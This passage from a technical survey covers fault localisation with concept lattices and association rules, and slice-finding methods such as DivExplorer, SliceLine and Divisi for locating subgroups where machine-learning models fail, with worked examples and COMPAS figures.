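| disjoint | independent | in two clusters with no rule below both | the order of the search doesn't matter |

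Combining mutants 1, 2 and 6 gives the easiest of these cases because they are independent of one another. The chapter uses mutants 1 and 7 to illustrate nesting, where one fault's set of failures lies inside the other's. Finding the lower fault then doesn't end the search, because the other fault's remaining failures are still unexplained.

The stopping rule works worst when two faults have identical sets of failing tests. Once the programmer finds one fault, the search marks the whole cluster as explained, and the programmer may not notice the second until tests still fail after the repair. Passing tests sometimes help distinguish the faults, because if more of them execute one faulty line than the other, the two lines belong to concepts with different lifts.

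For disjoint sets, Cellier and colleagues conclude that the lines of two independent faults never occur in the same failing run, so no rule can contain both. This holds only if every failing test that executes a faulty line also counts as detecting that fault. In practice, a run can execute two faulty lines while only one of them makes the output wrong. A rule can then contain both lines even though no test fails because of both faults.

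These relations depend on the test suite as well as on the faults. As the suite grows, disjoint sets can become overlapping but never nested, because each already contains a test that the other lacks. Nested sets can only become overlapping, while identical sets can become nested or overlapping. Overlapping sets stay overlapping, so adding tests never makes two such faults easier to separate in this sense, although it may add failures that only one of them causes.

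In the document model, one cause, {L, T}, matches 64 failing documents, the other, S, matches 68, and 24 match both. In a lattice of these rules, {L, T, S} would be below both causes. An engineer who accepted either cause as the explanation would still have to look for the other.

### Ranked lists and differences between runs

Some older methods look for the difference between a failing run and the passing ones. The union model of Renieris and Reiss removes from a failing run every line that some passing run also executes. Their nearest-neighbour method compares the failing run only with the most similar passing run. Both methods return nothing on the seven triangle inputs, because each failing run executes exactly the same lines as some passing run. Cellier and colleagues note that the union model often returns nothing, particularly for faulty conditions. The failure lattice still leads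 to line 84, because it also uses what the failing runs have in common.

A ranked list works well for two of the faults in the three-mutant program. Every run that executes line 74 or line 79 fails, so Tarantula would give both lines the maximum score, and the lattice adds little. The lattice helps more with line 84, which many passing runs also execute, and with deciding when to stop reading.

That decision is costly with a ranked list. The results from Aribi and colleagues in the previous section were averages over all faults. The separate pessimistic exam scores for the first and the last fault in each program show how far down the list a programmer has to read:

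| Versions | Fault | MultiLoc | Ochiai | Tarantula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two faults (6 versions) | first | 15.4% | 26.4% | 33.8% |
| | last | 43.8% | 62.8% | 68.9% |
| three faults (6 versions) | first | 13.0% | 28.0% | 34.9% |
| | last | 49.8% | 76.4% | 80.1% |
| four faults (3 versions) | first | 21.8% | 10.3% | 8.8% |
| | last | 63.7% | 75.2% | 78.0% |

With four faults, the simple formulas find the first one sooner than MultiLoc does, but a programmer using them must read about three quarters of the program to reach the last. A programmer who doesn't know the number of faults can't tell from the list whether reading on is worthwhile. MultiLoc has this problem too, because it also outputs a ranked list. The experiment did not include the failure lattice, so it doesn't measure how much a programmer would save by using one.

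*Improving Spectrum-Based Localization of Multiple Faults by Iterative Test Suite Reduction* (2023) describes the most popular response to this problem as repairing one fault at a time, then rerunning the tests and computing a new ranking after each repair. Aribi and colleagues object that each repair can go wrong. The 2023 paper's tool, FLITSR, looks for several faults at once. It works with progressively smaller test suites to find a "basis", a set of program elements that includes at least one element executed by each failing test. Because the basis accounts for all failures, it gives a ranked list something like the lattice's stopping rule. However, a failure is less strongly connected to an element that its test executes than to a fault that a programmer has recognised.

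Jones, Bowring and Harrold (2007), in *Debugging in Parallel*, proposed another approach, which divides the failing tests into groups and gives each group to a different developer. They use the number of groups as an early estimate of the number of active faults. In the three-mutant program, groups that matched the failure concepts would give an estimate of four faults, and two developers would be looking for the same fault in line 84. The lattice connects these two groups through concept 7, which is above both. Aribi and colleagues point to the opposite difficulty, that one test can execute several faults, so the groups overlap and the localisation becomes imprecise.

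Cellier and colleagues also compare their search with SBI, a ranking method with a stopping rule. When a programmer finds a fault, SBI deletes the runs that the fault accounts for and ranks the rest again. Marking concepts as explained has a similar effect but requires no new calculation after each fault.

### Lattices built directly from the spectrum

Sun, Li and Wen (2013), in *CLPS-MFL*, apply formal concept analysis without mining rules first. They turn the spectrum into a concept lattice and use three strategies based on the lattice's properties to identify the causes of failure. They tested the method on three programs with several faults.

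A lattice of the whole spectrum can include faults that cause fewer failures than the minimum support, which the failure lattice misses. In the three-mutant program, the failure lattice might have missed a fourth fault that made only three tests fail. But the lattice of the whole spectrum also contains concepts that describe only passing runs, or lines with no link to failure. The support and lift thresholds are there to remove these concepts so that a programmer does not have to read them.

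*IPSETFUL* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2016) turns the direct lattice into an iterative process. It sorts the program's statements into dangerous, sensitive and safe ones by their labels in the lattice. Developers check the dangerous statements, select the tests that cover dangerous or sensitive ones, and build a new lattice from these tests. They repeat this until no test in the suite fails and all statements in the lattice are safe. In experiments on several programs, the process helped identify most of the faults and spared developers from inspecting many correct statements.

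The stopping rule in IPSETFUL uses the test verdicts, so it depends less on a programmer's judgement than the one in the search by Cellier, Ducassé, Ferré and Ridoux, but it requires a new lattice in every round. Their search needs only one round of tests and relies on the competent debugger to decide whether a fault explains the failures.

### The cost of a lattice

In the worst case, every subset of the n properties is closed, so the lattice has 2ⁿ concepts, more than a billion for 30 properties.

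Real programs stay far below this limit because their lines depend on one another. Cellier and colleagues also report that the time to build a lattice grows linearly with the number of rows if the number of crosses per row is bounded. The number of lines in a program provides such a bound, but larger programs have a higher one. An engineer doesn't have to build the whole lattice in advance, because some algorithms build it gradually during the exploration.

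A long execution is less of a problem than a large program because the table records only whether each line ran. A loop that repeats a million times adds no more crosses than one that runs once. Merging lines that always run together makes the table smaller without changing the shape of the lattice.

Searching for suspicious sets of lines adds computing time. Aribi and colleagues measured this for MultiLoc, which builds no lattice and looks for as many sets as the program has executable lines. The search took 0.02 seconds on average for Tcas, with 65 executable lines and about 1,600 tests, and 5.24 seconds for Replace, with 245 lines and about 5,500 tests. Replace has less than four times as many lines and less than four times as many tests as Tcas, but took about 260 times as long. Even Replace is a small program, and *Improving Spectrum-Based Localization of Multiple Faults by Iterative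 Test Suite Reduction* describes computing time as a practical obstacle for earlier methods that look for several faults at once.

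## Mining rules for inputs on which a model fails

When an engineer mines failure rules from a model's evaluation results instead of a spectrum, the properties are mostly values of attributes, such as age or type of document, and some errors matter more than others. A hospital, for example, may worry more about diseases that a model misses than about false alarms.

In 2021, Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis dealt with both in *Looking for Trouble*, using a tool called DivExplorer. It extends frequent-itemset mining, which lists every set of properties that enough rows of a table share and is usually the first step in finding association rules.

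### How DivExplorer counts errors

DivExplorer treats each value of each attribute as a property, so "contains a table" and "contains no table" are both properties. A premise can include at most one value of each attribute. The running example has three yes/no attributes, so it has 26 possible premises instead of seven.

The user first has to split numeric attributes into ranges. Pastor and colleagues show that a finer split never hides a slice with an unusual error rate. The error rate for a range is a weighted average of the rates for its parts, so at least one part is at least as far from the overall rate as the whole range is. But the parts are smaller, and some may fall below the minimum size for the search.

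An outcome function then marks each test case as true, false or not counted. For the plain error rate, it marks failures as true and passes as false. The false-positive rate is the share of actual negatives that a model labels as positive. For this rate, the function marks an actual negative as true if the model labelled it positive and false if the model labelled it correctly. Actual positives are not counted.

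The search has four steps:

1. Write the outcome of each test case as three numbers: (1, 0, 0) for true, (0, 1, 0) for false and (0, 0, 1) for not counted.
2. Run an ordinary itemset miner, such as Apriori, which builds longer sets from shorter ones, or FP-growth, which works on a compressed copy of the table. Whenever the miner counts the test cases that match a set of properties, add up their three numbers too.
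3. Keep the set if the three sums together reach the minimum size.
4. For each set kept, divide the number of true outcomes by the number of true and false ones, and subtract the same rate for the whole dataset. The difference is the set's divergence.

For long documents with tables, the sums are 64 true, 56 false and none left out. The error rate is 64/120 = 0.533, and subtracting the overall rate of 0.141 gives a divergence of 0.392. Divergence ranks slices in the same order as lift, which divides by the overall rate instead of subtracting it.

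### Why the search can't prune on error rate

Like lift in the search for faulty lines, the error rate can rise or fall as a premise grows, so a low value is no safe reason to skip longer premises. The following premises from the running example each add one condition to the one before:

| Premise | Test cases | Failures | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 141 | 14.1% |
| long | 340 | 84 | 24.7% |
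| long, no table | 220 | 20 | 9.1% |
| long, no table, scan | 60 | 12 | 20.0% |

The error rate goes up, down and up again, while the two counts only fall. A search that dropped "long, no table" because of its low error rate would never reach the scans in that group.

DivExplorer therefore prunes only on the number of matching test cases. The debugging methods described earlier pruned on the number of failing tests, which is also safe and leaves fewer premises to examine. But a threshold on failures discards many slices on which a model does unusually well, such as the 500 documents that are neither long nor scans, where it fails on only 25.

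DivExplorer filters premises only by size, so its list contains every premise above the minimum size, with its correct divergence. The list also shows which properties bring a slice's error rate closer to the overall rate when added to the slice. Pastor and colleagues call these corrective items. "No table" is a corrective item for long documents, whose error rate is 10.6 points above the overall rate, while the rate for long documents with no table is 5.0 points below it.

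### False positives in COMPAS

Pastor and colleagues demonstrated the method on data on 6,172 criminal defendants. COMPAS, a proprietary system, had scored each defendant's risk of reoffending within two years. A false positive here is a defendant whom COMPAS rated high-risk but who did not reoffend.

| Group | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| all defendants | 0.088 |
| African-American men | 0.150 |
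| African-American men with no prior offences | 0.097 |
| African-American men with more than three prior offences | 0.267 |
| the same, aged 25 to 45 | 0.308 |

The last group made up 13% of the dataset, and its false-positive rate was three and a half times the overall rate. False negatives were concentrated in a different group. The system rated 69.8% of all defendants who reoffended as low risk, and 92.9% of those who were white and over 45.

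Which group is worst depends on the minimum group size, which was 10% of the dataset in this search. A follow-up paper, *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021), lowered it to 1.75%, or about 100 people. The worst group was then men under 25 with more than three prior offences, whose false-positive rate was 0.68. They made up about 2% of the dataset. The minimum size applies to the whole group, but the false-positive rate is calculated only from those who did not reoffend, so it is based on even fewer people.

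The complete search was fast enough for ordinary use. On a desktop computer, with a minimum size of 1%, DivExplorer took less than 20 seconds on five of six datasets, the largest of which had 50,000 rows. The sixth, a table of German credit data, took up to 150 seconds although it had only 1,000 rows. It had 21 attributes, more than any of the others, and the minimum size was only ten people, so a very large number of premises qualified. Calculating divergence and significance added less than 7% to the mining time.

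### Slice Finder and the cost of stopping early

Slice Finder, the earlier tool from Chung and colleagues, produces a much shorter list. It starts with single properties and adds conditions level by level. For each slice, it compares the model's loss with the loss on the rest of the data. If the difference is large enough and statistically significant, Slice Finder reports the slice and does not examine narrower versions of it. The search ends when it has found a set number of slices.

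This favours large slices with simple descriptions, as Chung and colleagues intended, but it can miss the combination that causes the failures. The running example shows how, if lift takes the place of Slice Finder's measure of the difference:

| Lift needed to report a slice | Slices reported |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | L, T, S |
| 2 | T and {L, S} |
| 3 | {L, T} |

With a lift threshold of 1.5, each property qualifies on its own, so the search never tests {L, T}. At 2, the search stops at T and combines L with S, so it reports T and {L, S}, neither of which is one of the two causes. At 3, it finds {L, T} but misses S, whose lift is only 1.85.

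Pastor and colleagues observed the same effect in an artificial dataset with 50,000 rows and ten random yes/no attributes, a to j. They trained a classifier to recognise rows in which a, b and c were equal, then flipped the correct labels of half of those rows so that the classifier would appear wrong. If the classifier has learned its task, the expected error rate is 12.5% both overall and for any single value of a, b or c, so ranking single properties by error rate would not single out these three attributes. The expected rate is 25% for rows in which a chosen pair of the three, such as a and b, both have a given value, and 50% for rows in which all three do.

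DivExplorer put the two triples, all zeros and all ones, at the top of its list. With default settings, Slice Finder reported the six pairs contained in them and stopped. It found the triples after Pastor and colleagues raised the threshold, but users with real data would not know how far to raise it. The search took 18 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for DivExplorer.

A small user study suggests that the difference matters to people who read the output. Pastor and colleagues trained a model on COMPAS data in which they had changed every outcome to "reoffends" for defendants over 45 with a misdemeanour charge. They asked 35 computer science students, in four groups, which slices the errors affected most. Of those who saw DivExplorer's results, 89% named the full combination or one of its two parts. Most of those who saw Slice Finder's results named only one part, because Slice Finder had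 stopped at single properties. Of those who saw only examples of right and wrong predictions, 20% named the combination or one of its parts.

### SliceLine's score and its bounds

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, also objected that Slice Finder's stopping rule can hide the slices with the largest errors. Their method looks for the K slices with the highest score, and the score weighs error against size:

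- score(P) = α × (lift − 1) − (1 − α) × (n/|ext(P)| − 1)

Here n is the number of test cases, |ext(P)| is the size of the slice, and α is a weight between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. For models that predict numbers, lift is the average loss in the slice divided by the average loss overall. The first term raises the score of slices with a high error rate, and the second lowers the score of small slices. The whole dataset scores 0. SliceLine reports only slices that score above 0 and contain at least 32 test cases or 1% of the dataset, whichever is larger.

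The weight has more influence than the formula suggests. If c is the share of all failures that fall in the slice, the formula becomes:

- score(P) = (n/|ext(P)|) × (αc − (1 − α)) − (2α − 1)

With α = 0.5, the second part is zero and the first is never positive, because c can't exceed 1, so no slice can score above 0. Sagadeeva and Boehm nevertheless call this weight balanced and list it as the default in their algorithm. With α = 0.95, a slice must contain more than 5.3% of all failures to score above 0, which means at least eight of the 141 in the running example.

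Like the error rate, the score can rise or fall when a premise grows, so SliceLine can't prune on the score itself. It calculates the highest score that a slice could possibly have from the slices one condition shorter, which Sagadeeva and Boehm call its parents:

- The slice is no larger than its smallest parent.
- Its total error is no larger than the smallest total among its parents. It also can't exceed the slice's size multiplied by the largest error of any single test case, again taking the parent for which this is smallest.
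- The bound on the score is the highest value of the formula for any size between the minimum and that of the smallest parent, with the total error as large as the second bound allows.

To compute the score bound, SliceLine needs to check only three slice sizes: the smallest allowed, the largest allowed, and the size at which every test case in the slice would have the maximum error. It skips a slice and all its extensions if the size bound is below the minimum size, or if the score bound is at most 0 or at most the Kth best score so far.

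In the running example, the parents of {L, T, S} are {L, T}, {L, S} and {T, S}. The smallest have 100 test cases and 36 failures. {L, T, S} would score highest if it contained exactly 36 test cases and all of them failed, so the upper bound on its score is 4.45 with α = 0.95. This is higher than the 2.28 scored by the best slice so far, {L, T}, so SliceLine has to count {L, T, S}, which scores 1.89. If one parent had contained only ten failures, the bound would have been −0.36 and SliceLine could have skipped the slice without counting it.

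With these bounds, the search is still exact, so it returns the true top K slices for the chosen weight and minimum size. DivExplorer is also exact, but it has to list every slice above the minimum size before ranking can begin.

### Three scores on the running example

Lift, Ochiai and SliceLine's score disagree about which slice is worst:

| Slice | Test cases | Failures | Lift | Ochiai | SliceLine, α = 0.95 |
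|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, T, S | 40 | 24 | **4.26** | 0.32 | 1.89 |
| L, T | 120 | 64 | 3.78 | **0.49** | **2.28** |
| L, S | 100 | 36 | 2.55 | 0.30 | 1.03 |
| T, S | 100 | 36 | 2.55 | 0.30 | 1.03 |
| T | 280 | 81 | 2.05 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| S | 260 | 68 | 1.85 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| L | 340 | 84 | 1.75 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

Lift depends only on the error rate, which rises from 53.3% to 60% when S joins L and T. The other two scores also depend on how many failures the slice leaves out. {L, T} contains 45% of all failures and {L, T, S} only 17%. Ochiai is the geometric mean of this share and the error rate. Adding S multiplies the error rate by 1.125 but the share by 0.375, so Ochiai falls. In SliceLine's score, the penalty for small size grows from 0.37 to 1.20, which outweighs the gain from the higher error rate.

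An engineer who wants to repair the model would do better to start with {L, T}, one of the two causes. The slice {L, T, S}, where both causes meet, would be better for a task such as choosing which documents a person should check by hand when there is time for only 40.

SliceLine's top-ranked combination depends on the weight α. It is {L, T} when α is between about 0.74 and 0.97, and {L, T, S} when α is higher. None of the three scores ranks the second cause, S, higher than fourth, because the stronger cause raises the scores of several combinations that include L or T.

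Ackerman, Bendavid and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Generation of Attention Rules For Containment of Machine Learning Model Errors*, combine the same two quantities with a harmonic mean, which gives {L, T} a score of 0.49 and {L, T, S} a score of 0.27. They illustrate the trade-off with a model that makes 50 errors on 1,000 inputs. A reviewer who can check 5% of the inputs might get a set of 37 with 13 errors, and one who can check 10% might get a set of 99 with 21 errors. The larger set contains more of the errors, but the model is wrong on a smaller share of the inputs in it.

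Their slices come from FreaAI, a tool that chooses numeric ranges from the data. For each combination of up to three attributes, it trains a decision tree to predict whether the model will be right. It keeps the leaves that are large enough and have significantly more errors than average. This can produce several thousand overlapping slices, which together often cover much of the dataset. Ackerman and colleagues therefore select a subset that covers many errors and stays within the reviewer's budget.

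### Subgroup discovery in 2025 and 2026

Slice search is a special case of subgroup discovery, a branch of data mining that dates from the 1990s and looks for describable parts of a dataset in which a target variable behaves unusually. In slice search, the target is the model's error. Researchers in subgroup discovery have long used upper bounds like SliceLine's, which they call optimistic estimates. Recent work extends the search to other measures of performance, wider tables, comparisons between models, and slices that a single rule can't describe.

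**Models that output probabilities.** Many classifiers return a probability, so the number of errors depends on the cut-off the user sets. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) avoids choosing a cut-off by using the ROC AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. It scores a slice by subtracting the slice's AUC from the overall AUC, then multiplying the difference by optional weights for size and for an even balance of positives and negatives.

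The weights strongly affect the size of the slices found. On a census dataset of almost 200,000 people, the five worst slices had an average of 25 people without weights, barely above the minimum of 20. With weights, and after a significance filter, the average was 6,753. Siegl and colleagues also derived optimistic estimates for their scores, which they used to prune the search. Pruning shortened one unweighted search from about 20 hours to 12 minutes, a factor of 101. It made the same search 6.4 times as fast with both weights set to 1, and no faster with both at 0.1. The largest of these speed-ups therefore came from the unweighted search, which gave the least useful results. Speed-ups were more consistent for a different measure, which counts how many negatives the model ranks above each positive. They ranged from 383 to 539 times on a credit dataset.

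To test whether the search finds a known weakness, Siegl and colleagues reversed the model's ranking for a planted slice of 54 people, which lowered the AUC on that slice from 0.90 to 0.10. The weighted search for low ROC AUC ranked this slice first, and the unweighted search missed it. Searches with two other performance measures returned only slices that barely overlapped with it. The test used only one planted slice, but it shows that the choice of measure can determine whether a search succeeds.

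**Tables with thousands of properties.** Complete searches become impractical when a table has very many columns, as when each word in a text is a property. *Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025) gives up completeness for speed. It samples rows (100 by default) and considers only premises that match at least one of them. It starts with single properties, keeps the best 50 under each ranking function, extends those by one property, and repeats this until the premises have three properties.

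The chance of missing a slice depends on its share of the rows, not on the size of the dataset. A random sample of 20 documents from the running example would contain none from {L, T, S} about 44% of the time. Divisi can also sample only from the failures. This slice makes up 17% of them, so the chance of missing it falls to about 2%.

Sivaraman and colleagues compared Divisi with complete searches on three datasets. On the datasets with 12 or 22 attributes, Divisi took about as long as a search like Slice Finder's. On 200,000 restaurant and business reviews with 2,000 word-based attributes, it was up to 100 times as fast, while a method based on DivExplorer ran out of memory. Divisi found more of the true top 50 slices when it sampled more rows or looked for larger slices.

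They also searched for prompts that lead language models to give unsafe answers, using 75,000 examples and 5,000 groups of related words as properties. The search took about six seconds. In one slice, where prompts had words about both law enforcement and laws, people had rated both sample answers unsafe 84% of the time. The law enforcement words alone gave 80% and the words about laws alone 52%, so most of the effect came from the law enforcement words. One of Divisi's ranking functions makes this comparison automatically, by dividing a slice's rate by the highest rate of any shorter version. In the running example, it gives {L, T} 1.84 but {L, T, S} only 1.13, because S adds little.

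Users can reorder the results by several such functions at once. In a study with 13 data scientists, 11 ranked slices by the rate of the outcome, and seven also looked for slices that contained a large share of the cases with that outcome. One participant wanted simple rules with more than one condition that covered around 10% of the data and had the highest possible error rate. It would be hard to know in advance which fixed score matches such a request.

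**Differences between two models.** If a slice is hard for every model, its high error rate doesn't help anyone choose between them. In *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, Xu and Vreeken (2026) search for slices in which two populations differ most, even if the slice as a whole looks ordinary. The populations can be two groups of people or the results of two models. Their method, DiffSub, favours large slices with large differences, and penalises slices in which the outcome still depends heavily on other attributes, since those attributes might explain the difference. It adjusts a rule's numeric limits gradually during the search, so the user doesn't have to split attributes into ranges beforehand.

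Xu and Vreeken compared two models that predict income from census data. Among people without a PhD and with capital gains above about $2,600, logistic regression was wrong in 20% of cases, while gradient boosting, a more flexible method, was wrong in 3%. Two thirds of this group had high incomes, compared with a quarter of the whole population. In simulated data with a planted slice, DiffSub recovered the slice more accurately overall than ordinary subgroup discovery and two methods for estimating treatment effects. It finds only one slice at a time, and its running time grows with the square of the number of rows.

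If an engineer only wants to compare the error rates of two versions of a model, an itemset miner may be enough. The follow-up to DivExplorer allows any number as an outcome, so the engineer could assign 1 to inputs on which only the new version fails, −1 to inputs on which only the old version fails, and 0 to the rest. The average in each slice would then be the change in its error rate.

**The worst slice of any given size.** Every score that combines error and size fixes a trade-off between them. In *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead let the user set a minimum size and look for the most unusual subgroup that meets it. They assume that the data consist of "atoms", regions within which the target always has the same distribution. They prove that an optimal subgroup for any minimum size can be built from whole atoms and at most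 one partial atom.

The running example has four atoms, because some combinations share an error rate: 660 documents at 5%, 220 scans at 20%, 80 documents at 50% and 40 at 60%. Taking them in order from the highest rate gives the worst subgroup of each size:

| Minimum size | Worst slice with one premise | Worst subgroup of any form |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | {L, T, S}, 60.0% | the same |
| 120 | {L, T}, 53.3% | the same |
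| 200 | T, 28.9% | {L, T} and 80 of the other scans, 40.0% |
| 340 | L, 24.7% | {L, T} or S, 31.8% |

The last subgroup contains exactly the documents with at least one of the two causes. No single premise can describe it, because a premise joins its properties with "and". DivExplorer, Slice Finder and SliceLine would have to report it as two slices.

With real data, the atoms are unknown, so the accompanying method, AtomSD, estimates them with a decision tree. Finding the best selection of atoms can take impractically long, so AtomSD adds or removes one at a time until the result stops improving. On 19 datasets with five minimum sizes each, AtomSD found the most unusual subgroup in 78 of 95 cases, and its average rank among five methods was 1.25.

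The other four methods were at a disadvantage in this test because Yang and colleagues did not retune each method's built-in balance between size and deviation for each minimum size. A method scored 0 when it returned no subgroup that was large enough, and this happened more often as the minimum rose. The comparison also left out complete miners such as DivExplorer, whose users can filter the list by size and take the worst slice that remains. The targets were numeric quantities such as house prices, so the experiments don't show how well AtomSD would find groups of a model's errors.

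## Concept lattices built from a model's errors

Unlike a list of slices, a concept lattice merges property sets that select the same inputs and shows which slices lie inside others.

### Sixteen property sets, nine slices

Suppose the documents in the running example have a fourth property, P, for "stored as a PDF". All 260 scans are PDFs, and so are 200 of the 400 documents with none of the other three properties. The model fails on ten of these 200.

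Four properties form 16 possible sets, counting the empty one, but they select only nine different groups of documents:

| Concept | Other sets with the same documents | Directly below | Documents | Failures | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no property | | | 1,000 | 141 | 14.1% |
| P | | no property | 460 | 78 | 17.0% |
| L | | no property | 340 | 84 | 24.7% |
| T | | no property | 280 | 81 | 28.9% |
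| S, P | S | P | 260 | 68 | 26.2% |
| L, T | | L and T | 120 | 64 | 53.3% |
| L, S, P | L, S and L, P | L and {S, P} | 100 | 36 | 36.0% |
| T, S, P | T, S and T, P | T and {S, P} | 100 | 36 | 36.0% |
| L, T, S, P | L, T, S and L, T, P | {L, T}, {L, S, P} and {T, S, P} | 40 | 24 | 60.0% |

The lattice shows that the long PDFs, which have an error rate of 36%, are the same 100 documents as the long scans. It also places {S, P} below P, so an engineer can compare scans with other PDFs. The model fails on 5% of the 200 PDFs that are not scans, so the format alone does not raise the error rate. An engineer who saw only the rule for long PDFs might suspect the format. The table can't show whether scans would fail less often in another format, because every scan in it is a PDF.

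### The software search on a model's errors

The bottom-up search that Cellier, Ducassé, Ferré and Ridoux designed for programs starts from the most specific concepts that match failing tests. Here all nine concepts are starting points, because every exact combination of properties includes some documents on which the model fails.

An engineer who accepts {L, T} as a cause marks it and {L, T, S, P}, the only concept below it, as explained. Accepting {S, P} removes {L, S, P} and {T, S, P} as well. The two causes match 108 of the 141 failures, and four concepts remain on the list of those to explain:

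| Remaining concept | Documents with exactly these properties | Failures | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| no property | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| P | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| L | 160 | 8 | 5% |
| T | 100 | 5 | 5% |

The engineer reads L, T and P, finds no cause, and moves up to the top concept, which has no property to read. The search then ends with 33 failures unexplained because nothing is left to explore. For a program, this result would mean that the programmer had overlooked a fault or set the minimum support too high. Here the 33 failures are the model's background error of 5%, which doesn't depend on any of the four properties. The search therefore never meets its condition for a successful stop, an empty list of unexplained failures.

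Stricter thresholds don't solve this. L and T have supports of 84 and 81, while the two causes, {S, P} and {L, T}, have supports of 68 and 64, so raising the minimum support would remove both causes first. Raising the minimum lift doesn't work either, because T has a lift of 2.05 and {S, P} only 1.85, so any minimum that removes T also removes {S, P}.

A better stopping rule for a model would compare error rates between groups of documents instead of waiting until no failures remain. Once the engineer sets aside the documents that match either cause, the remaining groups all fail at the same rate, so no property is left to investigate. With real data, the rates would differ a little by chance, and someone would have to decide how large a difference matters.

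Marking whole concepts as explained also attributes too many failures to a cause. The search attributes all 64 failures among the 120 long documents with tables to {L, T}, although about six of those documents would fail anyway at the background rate. The engineer's judgement is also less reliable than a programmer's. A programmer can check a suspected line against what the program should do at that point, but "long with a table" only describes a group of documents with a high error rate.

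### The nearest published methods

Searches of arXiv and the wider web up to early December 2026 found no failure lattice built from an AI model's evaluation results, though such work may exist under another name or inside a company. Mwafise's survey of order-based methods in machine learning, which extends to 2026, divides the methods' tasks into groups such as ranking, classification and clustering. The group closest to failure analysis is "explanation and auditing". Several published methods do use part of the idea.

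Suzuki, Iwashita and colleagues (2023), in *Rule Mining for Correcting Classification Models*, look for groups of inputs on which a simple change would correct the model's predictions. A correction rule X → δ adds the number δ to the model's score for every input with the properties X, which flips some of the model's yes/no predictions. Here, a rule's support is the share of the model's false positives, or of its false negatives, that the rule corrects. Its confidence is the share of flipped predictions that become correct.

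Their algorithm, CRMiner, groups property sets that match the same misclassified inputs, much as the failure lattice's support clusters do. As in a support cluster, the longest set in a group has the highest confidence. If its confidence is below the threshold, CRMiner skips the whole group. Otherwise, it can report just the shortest sets that meet the threshold, whereas Cellier and colleagues have the programmer read the longest.

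CRMiner still returned a very long list of rules, almost always more than 100 times as many as each of three other methods on four datasets. Suzuki and colleagues tested whether the extra rules were useful by planting ten regions, each with 3% to 5% of the data, in which one class was rarer in the training data than in later data. CRMiner's full list matched these regions best. To make the list readable, they clustered the rules by the inputs they matched and kept one rule from each cluster. Ten clusters for each direction of correction were too few, but 50 were enough to beat a decision tree in almost all cases. That leaves a flat list of up to 100 rules, which doesn't show when the inputs matched by one rule all fall within those matched by another.

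Garriga, Kralj and Lavrač (2008), in *Closed Sets for Labeled Data*, provide some theory for this kind of merging. They adapt closed sets to data with two classes by contrasting the positive and negative examples that each set covers. They prove that the resulting sets characterise the combinations of properties relevant to telling the classes apart. The two classes could be a model's failures and passes.

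**Disagreement among models.** In *Controversy Rules*, Zeev-Ben-Mordehai, Duivesteijn and Pechenizkiy (2018) search for describable groups of inputs on which five classifiers disagree. Their basic score is the entropy of the five predictions for each input, averaged over the group. It is 0 if the classifiers always agree and grows as their votes become more evenly split. On data about Titanic passengers, the average was 0.294 overall and 0.842 for the 52 men who boarded at Cherbourg with first- or second-class tickets.

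Five classifiers that all make the same mistake have an entropy of 0, so measuring disagreement misses the failures they share. When the correct answer is known, Zeev-Ben-Mordehai and colleagues can add it as five extra votes, so that shared mistakes count too. This moved third-class women over 23 from fifth place to first.

Their list doesn't use closed sets, so it can describe the same cases more than once. On a dataset of mushrooms, the six highest-ranked descriptions each matched 384 cases. The top three had the same score and shared two conditions on stalk colour. They differed only in the third condition, which was a lack of odour, a type of ring or the presence of bruises. These three descriptions almost certainly match the same mushrooms, so a lattice would merge them into one concept.

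**Which classifier got which input right.** Kashnitsky and Ignatov (2015), in *Can FCA-based Recommender System Suggest a Proper Classifier?*, do apply formal concept analysis to the correctness of predictions. The rows of their table are training inputs, the columns are classifiers, and a cross means that the classifier got the input right when it was left out of training. Their toy example has eight inputs and four classifiers:

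| Classifier | Inputs it got right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 6 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4, 8 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 6, 7, 8 |

To label a new input, the method finds the most similar training inputs and chooses the classifier that got most of them right. Input 9 is most similar to inputs 4, 5 and 7, so it goes to classifier 2. Input 10 is most similar to 1, 6 and 8, so it goes to classifier 4.

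Kashnitsky and Ignatov write that the method outperformed its three base classifiers in all cases, but their accuracy figures don't fully support this. In eight comparisons with the best base classifier, on four datasets with two groups of settings, the method was more accurate in five, equally accurate in one and slightly less accurate in two. On a dataset of digits, it raised accuracy from 91.7% to 94.7%.

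The lattice contributes little to this result because the method uses only the concepts just below the top, which in the toy example are the four rows above. If crosses marked wrong answers instead, lower concepts would show which inputs several classifiers all get wrong, such as inputs 2 and 4 for classifiers 1 and 4. But the columns would still be classifiers, so the lattice wouldn't describe what those inputs have in common.

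Recent tools for language models group failures without a lattice. *ProbeLLM* (2026) has a language model describe each error, clusters the failures by similarity, and uses nearby inputs that the tested model got right to find the limits of each cluster. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) sorts wrong answers into a taxonomy with up to three layers. Its categories describe weaknesses in reasoning, such as misinterpreting a concept, rather than properties of the inputs.

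Other researchers have built concept lattices from the knowledge stored in language models. *From Tokens to Lattices* (2025) reconstructs tables of objects and attributes, such as animals and their behaviour, from the probabilities that a model assigns to words. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies formal concept analysis to models' internal representations. Such a lattice describes a model's knowledge, so an engineer would still have to compare it with the facts to find errors.

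López Rodríguez, de las Peñas Cabrera and Hernández Solano (2025), in *Logical validation of neural networks*, propose checking a network's predictions near an input against the training data. They would make small changes to the input, record the network's predictions, and extract all exact implications from the resulting table. The input's score would be the share of these implications that also hold in the training data. The paper, published in November 2025, describes a plan and reports no results.

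### Hypotheses that allow no exceptions

An older tradition uses concept lattices to find properties that occur in only one class. The JSM method, which Viktor Finn proposed in the late 1970s, is named after John Stuart Mill. Mill argued that if several instances of a phenomenon have only one circumstance in common, that circumstance is the phenomenon's cause or effect.

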